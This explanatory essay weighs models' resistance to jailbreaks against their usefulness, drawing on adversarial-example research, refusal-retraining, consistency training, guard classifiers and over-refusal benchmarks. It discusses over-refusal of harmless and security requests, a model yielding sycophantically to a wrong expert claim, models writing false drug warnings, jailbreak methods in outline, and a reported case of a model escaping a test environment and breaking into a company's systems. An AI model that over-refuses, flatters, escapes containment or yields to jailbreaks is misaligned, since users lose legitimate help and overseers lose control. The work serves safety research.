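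A measurement also goes out of date as attackers change their methods. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), published before the chatbot tests, describes many effective techniques for misusing generative AI and calls for continuous development of safeguards. To find out how a policy would work, a developer would have to keep measuring *p* for each form of request after introducing the policy, and check whether attackers switched to other forms.

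Many decisions don't need a precise estimate of how many requests are malicious. If *H* is 10 million times *B*, the model should refuse unless malicious requests are rarer than about 1 in 10 million, which no company could easily establish. If *H* is half of *B*, the model should help even if most of the people asking mean harm. The share of malicious requests matters most between these extremes, as with questions about software vulnerabilities or drug doses, where many honest people need a detailed answer and a few could do serious damage with it.

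## Whether resistance to attack costs usefulness

A developer can make a chat model harder to attack by making it more suspicious, but a suspicious model may be less useful to honest people. How much this matters depends on why the trade-off exists. It could be unavoidable, so that no possible model is both very useful and very resistant. It could be a pattern among today's models, where the more resistant ones tend to be less useful. Or it could come from a particular way of making models resistant, in which case a better method might avoid it. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, notes that gains in safety can reduce accuracy and that no framework exists for navigating such trade-offs, which is consistent with all three possibilities.

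### Attacks on image classifiers

Researchers had this argument about image classifiers before they had it about chat models. A change too small for people to notice can make a classifier confidently mislabel a picture, and a picture altered this way is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers rely on faint patterns that really do predict the label, and that attackers alter those patterns. Many researchers had thought adversarial examples exposed quirks or statistical accidents.

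To test this, the researchers took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and picked a class at random for each picture. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, then changed its label to match. A picture might now have the label "cat" and still look exactly like a dog. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original pictures. The visible shapes in the training pictures were almost useless for predicting the new labels, so the classifier must have learned mainly from the faint alterations. In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one (all dogs might become cats, for instance), so a classifier that learned from the visible shapes would get the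 test pictures wrong. The new classifier still got 43.7% right.

This is the clearest precedent for the view that attacks exploit adaptations. Training rewarded accuracy, the faint patterns improved accuracy, and the attacks worked by changing those patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that not every adversarial example works this way. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) checked whether pictures that fooled one classifier also affected four others, trained in the same way from different random seeds. Altering a useful pattern should affect all of them, but exploiting a blind spot in one classifier's weights should affect only that one. The smallest alterations often exploited blind spots, while larger ones mostly changed useful patterns. When the researchers slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured pictures designed to fool only one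 classifier, it went back to the correct label about 86% of the time. A blind spot like this doesn't help accuracy, so a developer could in principle remove it without making the classifier less useful.

Removing a vulnerability can also make a network less useful even if the vulnerability is only a by-product of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. The overlap rarely matters on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target, and the small effects add up. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap generally made the networks easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the overlap. If the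 same is true of large networks, resistance would use up capacity, even though training never favoured the vulnerability itself. The evidence from a real image classifier is less direct, because the researchers could not control or directly measure its overlap.

### A case where accuracy and resistance conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple problem in which the trade-off is unavoidable. A classifier predicts a label of +1 or −1 from one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number with a variance of 1 and a mean slightly above zero when the label is +1 and slightly below zero when it is −1.

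Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the right direction. Each one has the right sign only about 51% of the time. Their average has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, so it classifies about 99.9% of cases correctly.

Suppose an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. That is tiny compared with the variation in each weak feature, but it moves the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03. The average is now wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is still right 95% of the time, because a shift of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

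A more sophisticated classifier has the same problem, because the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would if the other label were correct. Consider a classifier that is right 99% of the time without an attack. In 5 of every 100 ordinary cases, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones usually contradict it. The classifier makes only one mistake in 100, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, the strong feature is right in 95 of every 100 cases, but the weak features now contradict it. The classifier can't distinguish these conflicts from the ordinary ones, so it gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19 cases. In the other five, all the evidence points to the wrong label. In general, a classifier with an error rate of δ without an attack has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. A classifier with 96% ordinary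 accuracy can therefore have at most 76% under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% in both conditions.

Take-the-best would use only the strong feature, since that is the most valid cue. Here it is almost five percentage points less accurate than the average in ordinary use, but this attack doesn't affect it at all. If all mistakes are equally bad, take-the-best does better overall once attackers have altered more than about 5% of the inputs. Ordinary training wouldn't produce this rule, though, because rewarding only accuracy on unaltered inputs favours the weak features.

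### Whether real data force the choice

The example proves that some problems have an unavoidable trade-off, but real problems may not be like it. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that either label in the example can produce the same features. They found that real pictures of different classes are well separated. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference at any point, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a typical attack changes each point by at most 0.031, while the closest two training pictures from different classes were 0.212 apart. After they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy pictures, the gap was at least three times the size of a typical attack in all four collections they examined.

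They then proved that if classes are at least 2*r* apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists any change smaller than *r*. This classifier assigns each picture to the nearest class. A picture that moves by less than *r* is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other, so its label doesn't change. But the proof doesn't show how to find such a classifier from a limited sample, because the rule requires knowing every picture that could belong to each class.

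Classifiers trained to resist attack with the methods available in 2020 were less accurate on ordinary pictures. An ordinary classifier got 93.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures right and none of them under attack. The most resistant classifier in the main comparison got 84.5% right and 48.6% under attack. But part of this loss in ordinary accuracy came from the training method. Dropout is a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Adding it to one defence raised ordinary accuracy on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, from 92.4% to 95.2%, and accuracy under attack from 51.4% to 55.2%. The best ordinary classifier scored 96.7%, so dropout closed most of the gap in ordinary accuracy without reducing resistance.

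If an honest user and an attacker send exactly the same words, and the model knows nothing else about them, it can't help one and refuse the other. The developer then has to weigh the benefits of helping against the harm. But many jailbreaks disguise requests that a model should refuse no matter who sends them. Those requests differ in meaning from harmless ones, however similar they look, so in principle a model could refuse them without becoming less useful. That leaves open whether developers can easily train a model to do this.

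### The cost of steering a language model

Steering a language model means adding a vector to its activations as it runs, as Lu and colleagues did when they moved models along the Assistant Axis. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derived mathematically how the trade-off depends on the strength of the steering, *r*. They measured alignment, *B*, as the probability of an acceptable answer minus the probability of an unacceptable one, so it runs from −1 to 1, and helpfulness, *P*, as the probability of a correct answer to a question that has one.

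Their result for alignment is a lower limit:

*B* ≥ tanh(*ar* + arctanh *B*₀)

Here *B*₀ is the alignment before the push, and *a* depends on the model and on how well the push separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. The graph of tanh is S-shaped, nearly straight in the middle and flat at the ends. The guaranteed alignment therefore rises roughly in proportion to *r* at first, unless *B*₀ is very close to −1, and approaches 1 as the push gets stronger.

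Their result for helpfulness is an upper limit:

*P* ≤ *P*₀ / [*P*₀ + *c*(1 − *P*₀)(1 + *b*²*r*²/2)]

*P*₀ is the helpfulness before the push, and *b* and *c* depend on the model and the question. For small pushes, this limit falls in proportion to *r*².

The difference between linear and quadratic comes from how a model turns scores into probabilities, which it does by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 80% and two wrong answers have 10% each. A push unrelated to the question will favour some wrong answers and disfavour others. If it raises one wrong answer's score by *x*, relative to the right answer, and lowers the other's by *x*, the combined weight of the wrong answers goes from 0.2 to 0.1(e^*x* + e^−*x*). For small *x* this is about 0.2(1 + *x*²/2), because the two changes nearly cancel and leave only the squared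 term. Doubling *x* from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore quadruples the drop in the right answer's probability, from about 0.08 percentage points to 0.32.

When the push is aimed at the behaviour in question, its effects don't cancel out, because it favours every acceptable answer over every unacceptable one. If the model starts with *B* = 0, the guaranteed alignment is about 0.10 when *ar* is 0.1 and 0.20 when *ar* is 0.2. A small push can therefore improve alignment by a worthwhile amount with very little loss of usefulness, while a large one mostly reduces usefulness further.

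The alignment result requires that a flat boundary separate the final activations for acceptable answers from those for unacceptable ones, and that the push move the model across it. The helpfulness result requires that the push act like random noise on the most likely answers to the question, and even then its upper limit on helpfulness holds only with high probability. Actual helpfulness could also be far below that limit, so the limit can't guarantee that a small push reduces helpfulness only slightly. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

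Wolf and colleagues ran these experiments mainly on two versions of Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023. As they strengthened the push, alignment followed the predicted S-shape, and accuracy on questions about subjects such as medical genetics and international law fell roughly along the predicted curve. A push of 2.5 was enough to reverse the model's usual behaviour, while accuracy fell only moderately.

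The assumption of random noise is least plausible for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which matter most for over-refusal. A question about medical genetics is mostly unrelated to a push towards refusing harmful requests, but the push could make the model more likely to refuse both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Over-refusal would then grow about as fast as alignment. The experiments measured knowledge and coding, so they don't test this.

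The theorem also describes steering applied to every prompt. Lu and colleagues' intervention acted only below a threshold, and it didn't lower overall scores on their tests of ability. Wolf and colleagues note that further training needn't add random noise as steering does. Their result is therefore good evidence that steering every prompt reduces usefulness, but not that every defense must.

### Comparing today's models

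To find out whether more resistant models are less useful, researchers need to test the same models on both harmful and harmless requests. XSTest, a widely used set of 450 prompts, pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. OR-Bench tests whether models refuse harmless requests, using a much larger set of prompts generated by language models.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection of five tests, including XSTest and a set of harmful requests called HarmBench, to make safety results comparable between developers. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists six leading models' scores as of November 2025, out of a best possible 1. They ranged from 0.40 for Grok 4 to 0.98 for GPT-5 on HarmBench, but only from 0.95 to 0.99 on XSTest. GPT-5 did much better than Grok 4 on harmful requests without doing worse on XSTest, where both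 scored 0.97.

This is evidence against a large trade-off among those models, but XSTest may have become too easy to reveal a smaller one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, a page that analyses the results of 81 models, marks the test as saturated. The overall score also combines harmless and unsafe prompts, so it doesn't measure only over-refusal. A company that spends more on safety may also build better models in general, so comparing models from different companies doesn't show what any one model would gain or lose if its developer made it more suspicious.

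On 1 December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that includes a version of OR-Bench. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. A model's score is a weighted average of how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones about the same kinds of harm, with refusals counting more.

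That prevents a model from getting the top score by refusing everything, but a single score can hide a trade-off. Suppose refusals of harmful requests count twice as much as answers to harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3%, and so would a model that refuses 90% and answers 88%. The second model would be much more pleasant to use but much easier to misuse, so anyone looking for a trade-off needs both rates.

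The index also covers harms for which we would expect the trade-off to be mildest. Artificial Analysis left out harms where the right response is a matter of judgement, and limited the first version to those that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Honest people lose little when a model refuses such requests, but more when it refuses questions about drug doses or software vulnerabilities, so a model could do well on this index and still frustrate a nurse or a security researcher. Comparisons between open and closed models also need care, because the company tested closed models through their developers' own services but ran open ones without separate safety filters.

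Current models differ greatly in how well they resist attack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reported in November 2026 that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. In July of that year, FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four models and estimated what it would cost to break their safeguards reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while breaking those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. These tests measured only resistance to attack, so they don't show whether, or how much, the extra protection makes a model less useful to honest users.

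### What harmless controls reveal

A model that has stopped telling harmful requests from harmless ones can still score well on a test that uses only harmful requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with four small open models in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (September 2026). They sent the models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, each in plain text and in an encoding of the kind attackers use. The table shows how often the models refused.

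| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

A high refusal rate on encoded harmful requests doesn't show that a model can tell them from harmless ones. All four models had high rates, and Llama's was the highest, but Llama refused harmless encoded requests just as often, so its refusals no longer depended on what the request was for. Encoding raised Mistral's refusals of harmful requests from 38% to 91%, but it raised refusals of harmless requests even more. Qwen still distinguished fairly well between the two kinds, though it refused encoded harmful requests no more often than Mistral did.

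When the researchers put plain, readable requests inside the text that normally accompanies the encoded ones, this surrounding text accounted for most of the loss in two models, while the encoded characters accounted for most of it in a third. The results also varied with the encoding. With a different one, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, while Mistral refused everything because it couldn't read the text.

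Testing a model only on harmful requests can also hide progress. Zhang and colleagues followed one model through successive stages of training. Its refusal rate for encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. But the gap between that rate and its refusal rate for encoded harmless requests grew from 20 to 46 percentage points, mostly because it refused fewer harmless ones.

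The missing control, encoded harmless requests, is easy to run. Tests of encoded attacks usually send harmful requests, and over-refusal tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench use plain text. Wei and colleagues ran a harmless control alongside each of their attacks in 2023, but it was a single prompt, and they used it to check the model's ability to answer. The new results come from models far smaller than the leading ones, so the exact rates may not carry over, but the measurement problem applies to models of any size.

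### Refusal as a shortcut

Llama seems to follow a simple rule of refusing anything in a suspicious format. Such a rule could be sensible if honest people almost never use the format. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether the models were right to refuse. Anyone who defends a model's trust in users by pointing to its usual environment has to judge its refusals the same way, by how often the cue that triggers them indicates harm.

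Alarming words are a cue of this kind, and they can be much more reliable in training than in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the requests in refusal training are harmful, and that words such as "bomb" or "kill" appear in 80% of the harmful requests and 4% of the harmless ones. About 95% of the requests with such a word are then harmful, so a model that learns to refuse them will score well. Now suppose that only 1 in 1,000 requests from the public is harmful, and that the words appear at the same rates. Only about 2% of the requests with an alarming word are then harmful. A model that refuses them all will turn away about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one, which may be justified only for the most dangerous subjects.

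In that case the refusals would be adapted to refusal training but mismatched with ordinary use, as misplaced trust can be. They would also be a case of base-rate neglect, like that of the people who ignored how many engineers and lawyers there were. A developer could weaken the shortcut by adding harmless requests that contain alarming words to the training data, so that the words alone no longer predict the right response.

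The same shortcut also helps attackers, because someone who knows which words trigger a refusal can avoid them. If a model relies on the words alone, its developer can stop more attacks only by making it refuse at milder words, which also turns away more honest people. A model that responds to what a request would help someone do could stop more attacks and turn away fewer honest people, as Ackerman and Panickssery's retrained model did.

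## What happens when a shortcut is removed, overridden or guarded

A developer who finds attackers exploiting a shortcut can retrain the model to drop it, get the model to override it by reasoning, or leave it in place and have a separate detector block dangerous exchanges. The developer can also remove dangerous knowledge from the model, so that a successful attacker learns less. Testing the same model before and after each change shows whether, and how much, the change worsens the model's performance in ordinary use.

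### Retraining models to refuse

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) retrained five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters to fix a weakness in how such models refuse. Erasing a single direction from a model's activations was enough to disable refusal, and all six types of jailbreak they tested weakened that direction. They found the direction, blocked it, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests without it. They then found the new direction the model had come to rely on, blocked both, and trained again, for ten rounds. Throughout, they also trained the model to keep answering harmless requests as it did before.

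They compared this with recovery training, which uses examples that begin as a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. Qi and colleagues had used such examples to deepen refusals. The table shows the average success rate of the six attacks and the share of XSTest's harmless but alarming prompts that each model answered.

| Model | Attacks: before | Attacks: recovery training | Attacks: new method | XSTest: before | XSTest: recovery training | XSTest: new method |
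|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 30% | 46% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 98% | 26% | 92% |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 98% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% | 39.6% | 4.6% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 9.0% | 1.1% | 94% | 98% | 96% |

On Llama2-7B, recovery training stopped most of the attacks that had worked, but the model then answered fewer than half as many harmless prompts as before. On Llama3-8B, recovery training and the new method both left the model very resistant, but it answered 26% of the harmless prompts after recovery training and 92% after the new method. Most of the loss on that model therefore came from the training method rather than from resistance itself. Llama2-7B was harder to protect without a large loss of harmless answers. None of the five methods Coalson and Hong tried on it left it answering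 more than 60% of the harmless prompts.

The XSTest figures are rough because they come from only 50 prompts, so the difference between 98% and 92% is three prompts. The comparison also favours the new method because it trained the models on 200 other XSTest prompts. In Coalson and Hong's tests, average compliance on XSTest fell from 92.4% to 79.6%. The 88.5% compliance they report for harmless requests is higher because it averages XSTest with ordinary requests, nearly all of which the models answered.

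They also varied how much weight the training gave to preserving harmless answers. Before training, the four strongest attacks succeeded against Gemma2-2B 54.8% of the time. With the highest weight they tried, training cut this to 1.8%, and the model still complied with 94.5% of harmless requests. With no weight on harmless answers, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, but compliance was only 40.8%. Lowering attack success by the last 1.7 percentage points therefore reduced compliance by 53.7 points.

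### Training a model to ignore the framing

Coalson and Hong changed how models refuse. Consistency training is aimed more directly at the shortcuts that lead a model to comply. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a user's guess at the answer to a multiple-choice question. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, had the model write an answer to the full prompt, while an unchanged copy of it saw the prompt without the guess. For each token of the answer, they calculated

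log *p*(token | full prompt, model) − log *p*(token | plain prompt, copy)

If the model gave a token a probability of 80% and the copy gave it 10%, the difference in log probability is log 8, or about 2.08, and training makes the model less likely to write that token. Older versions of the method train the model to imitate answers prepared in advance.

Han and colleagues first used this against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Across three models, the share of answers that matched a user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 8.1%. A model sometimes picks the same wrong answer without any suggestion, so they also measured how much the suggestion itself raised the rate. That increase shrank from 5.6–13.3 percentage points, depending on the model, to 1.2–3.5. Accuracy on questions without a suggestion hardly changed.

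The experiment found almost no harm from removing the shortcut, but it couldn't have detected the most likely harm, because every suggestion was wrong in both training and testing. Real users are sometimes right, so their opinions can be useful evidence when the model is unsure. Suppose a model can't determine which of two answers is right, and users who suggest one of them are right 70% of the time. The model would be right 70% of the time if it followed their suggestions, but only 50% if it ignored them. To measure this loss of accuracy, researchers would have to include correct suggestions at a realistic rate.

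Han and colleagues then trained models to respond to a jailbreak as they would to the same harmful request made directly. To test the defense, they trained another language model to break each defended model and gave it up to 40 tries at each of 83 new requests. The table shows the share of requests on which it succeeded and the defended models' scores on three ability tests, both before and after the defensive training.

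| Model | Successful attacks | Following instructions | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% → 0% | 84.3% → 68.4% | 40.9% → 43.4% | 89.2% → 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 1.2% | 84.1% → 76.2% | 57.1% → 37.9% | 80.8% → 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% → 0% | 74.1% → 62.1% | 62.6% → 57.6% | 90.6% → 88.4% |

The protection is impressive, but the models lost more capability than "minimal" suggests. Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points in both science and mathematics. The other two models lost little or nothing on those tests but lost 12 to 16 points on following instructions. We would expect that pattern if jailbreaks exploit instruction following, because a model that has learned to disregard the instructions wrapped around a harmful request may disregard harmless instructions too.

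The loss may still be avoidable. The jailbreak training used only 100 harmful requests and their disguised versions, so it didn't teach the models which unusual instructions to keep following. Ackerman and Panickssery included harmless tasks when they trained a model against many-shot jailbreaking, and the model kept its ability to learn from examples. Adding harmless requests with the same kinds of framing to the jailbreak training would be a fairer test of whether the capacity and the weakness can be separated.

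The older method, in which the model imitates prepared answers, also reduced successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b to zero, but it did so by making the model nearly useless. The model then got 3.5% of the science questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

### Excessive helpfulness in medicine

A shortcut can be worth removing even if no attacker exploits it. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead. Both names refer to the same drug, so the letter would be false, and earlier tests had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama3-8B wrote it for 47. Llama3-70B refused most often, for 21 of the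 50.

A patient who didn't know that the names meant the same thing could make a similar request in good faith, so the presumption that users are honest doesn't explain the models' mistake. The models had the information to detect such a misunderstanding, and following the instruction helped nobody in this case.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on 300 examples of refusing such requests and explaining why. They then tested the models on cancer drugs that weren't in the training examples. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and it gave the correct reason 79% of the time. Llama3-8B's refusal rate rose from 30% to 99%. Both models also refused similar requests about singers, writers and places.

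The training seems to have made the models reject too many valid requests. Chen and colleagues gave the retrained models 20 such requests, half of them based on real drug recalls. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12, and both refused more often than before training. Twenty requests are too few for a precise rate, but refusing a quarter or more of valid requests is a real drawback. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training didn't lead to over-rejection, and scores on ten general and medical tests barely moved. But general tests of knowledge couldn't reveal the problem, because they don't include requests to write a warning about a recalled drug.

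### Overriding a shortcut by reasoning

Retraining changes a model's disposition to use a shortcut. An override leaves that disposition in place and depends on the model detecting when it is about to go wrong. Stanovich's followers recommend this kind of override for people in hostile environments.

Chen and colleagues tried a simple form of this by changing the prompt. When they told the models that they could refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 false letters and GPT-4 refused 32. When they also told the models to recall how the two drug names were related, each refused 47 and gave the right reason. The models already knew how the names were related but didn't use that knowledge until the prompt told them to.

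This remedy requires someone to know in advance which fact the model should recall, and a developer can't do that for every possible request. The smaller Llama3-8B often refused without identifying the error, as if it had only learned that refusing was allowed. Chen and colleagues tested their valid requests on the retrained models but not with these prompts, so we don't know how many valid requests the models would have refused with the prompts.

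Warnings can also make matters worse. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts meant to counter several ordinary cognitive biases in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. All three models tended to pick the first option in a list, and the prompts improved a measure of how little position affected their choices by 40.5%. But they lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgements involving anchors, base rates and sunk costs. This may be because a model can easily follow an instruction to ignore the order of a list, whereas a warning about base rates doesn't show it how to do the calculation.

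Huang and colleagues also steered the activations of the Llama and Qwen models to suppress biases, which reduced biased responses by 26% to 32%. Llama's scores on other tests hardly changed, but Qwen's fell by up to 19 points when the steering targeted judgement biases. Wolf and colleagues' analysis of steering suggests that some decline in performance is likely, but it does not predict such a large difference between two models.

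Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to catch its mistakes, but the model may not act on what it finds. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, and before retraining, their attacker still succeeded on every request. They also describe a prompt that asked about the causes of lung cancer and said that a leading expert favoured a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B recalled the study that pointed to the right answer and identified that answer as likely correct, but then chose the expert's answer, commenting "So I have to go with that." The researchers picked this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens. After consistency training, the model gave the right answer.

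Training a model to reason specifically about safety rules works better than reasoning alone. This training reduced harm without an obvious loss of ability in OpenAI's o1 and in the models repaired in *Self-Jailbreaking*. But once developers have to train the override, overriding a shortcut differs only in degree from retraining it. Every override also uses more computing and time, because the model writes more before it answers.

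### Putting a guard around the model

A guard classifier blocks exchanges that look dangerous, without changing the chat model's tendency to trust users and follow instructions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic built such a guard for Claude. The company wrote principles about which content is allowed and which isn't, concentrating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It used Claude to generate many example requests and answers of both kinds, then trained one classifier to screen users' messages and another to screen the model's answers.

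Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break an early prototype of the classifiers. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic tested an improved version with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86% worked without the classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%.

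Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. Four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could have updated them as attacks came in.

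The next version has two stages. A probe, which is a detector that needs very little computing, reads the chat model's own activations and screens every exchange. It sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing and reads the user's message and the model's answer together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so about 99% of the exchanges the probe found suspicious were allowed through. A false alarm at the first stage therefore usually leads to a little extra computing rather than a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system adds about 1% to the computing needed when it guards Claude Opus 4.

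The probe can use an internal sign of harm, like the one Zhao and colleagues found in Qwen2, to block a request even when the chat model would have complied. In effect, it supplies some of the checking that Scholten and colleagues thought language models lacked.

People spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts attacking the new system. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, which let them get substantial answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The older system had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times as many per attempt, though the new system's rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single discovery. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

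The drop in refusals is probably smaller than the 87% Anthropic announced, which comes from comparing 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the new system with their own version of the older one, the older one refused 0.073% of real traffic, which would make the drop about a third. The 0.05% also counts every query the system flagged, including any that really were attacks. If 1 query in 10,000 is an attack and the system catches them all, four of every five refusals still affect honest users, though that is only 4 queries in 10,000.

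A guard can also make the remaining attacks less useful, because disguising a request can make the model's answer less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of disguising a request to get it past the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions without a disguise, but only 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other.

Of the interventions tested so far, this one has the best measured balance between protection and drawbacks, and it leaves useful dispositions intact. The drawbacks are small partly because few honest people need detailed help with chemical or nuclear weapons, so a guard can refuse such requests without affecting many of them. Even there, some users are affected more than others, since the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifier did. A guard for computer security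 would have to distinguish between attackers and defenders, who often word their requests the same way.

### Removing what an attacker wants

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on a guard, because anyone who runs the model can leave the guard out. Refusal training may also fail. According to TechInformed, government evaluators found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

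Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, hoping to keep the model's general programming skill (InternetUA, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів*, 2026). In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved far more than Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

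Removing knowledge from a model is different from removing a shortcut. A user with a false story may find Kimi K3.1 Pro as easy to persuade as before, and the attack would count as a success if the model tried to help. But the help can do less harm, which lowers *H* in the rule for when helping is worth the risk. It also lowers *B*, the benefit to honest users, because a security researcher testing a company's own software needs the same skill. The missing knowledge affects attackers and honest users alike, whereas a model that judges requests has at least a chance of telling them apart.

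The small effect suggests that much of the ability to attack software comes with the ability to write it, although the filtering may also have missed relevant material. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so it was still good at programming after the cuts. But Constantin gives no coding score for the version without the cuts, so we can't say how they affected ordinary programming.

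### Defenders who are refused help

The drawbacks of caution have drawn the most complaints in computer security. In *The safety penalty*, published by Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the time that defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as analysing malicious software. He argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose open models with fewer restrictions.

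Bianco's main example comes from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. Switching to an open model, GLM-5.2, delayed the company's response. This anecdote shows that a refusal can hurt a defender in an emergency, but not how often that happens. Bianco gives no refusal rates, though he sensibly advises security teams to start measuring them.

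Bianco's argument amounts to a claim about *B* and *H*. If attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, a refusal prevents little harm, while defenders lose a lot. Whether attackers can get such help depends on how far open models lag behind restricted ones in hacking, which changes with each release. Even if he is right, a provider could reduce the penalty for defenders by checking who its customers are and giving security teams a less restricted model.

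### Whether misuse training turns agents against their users

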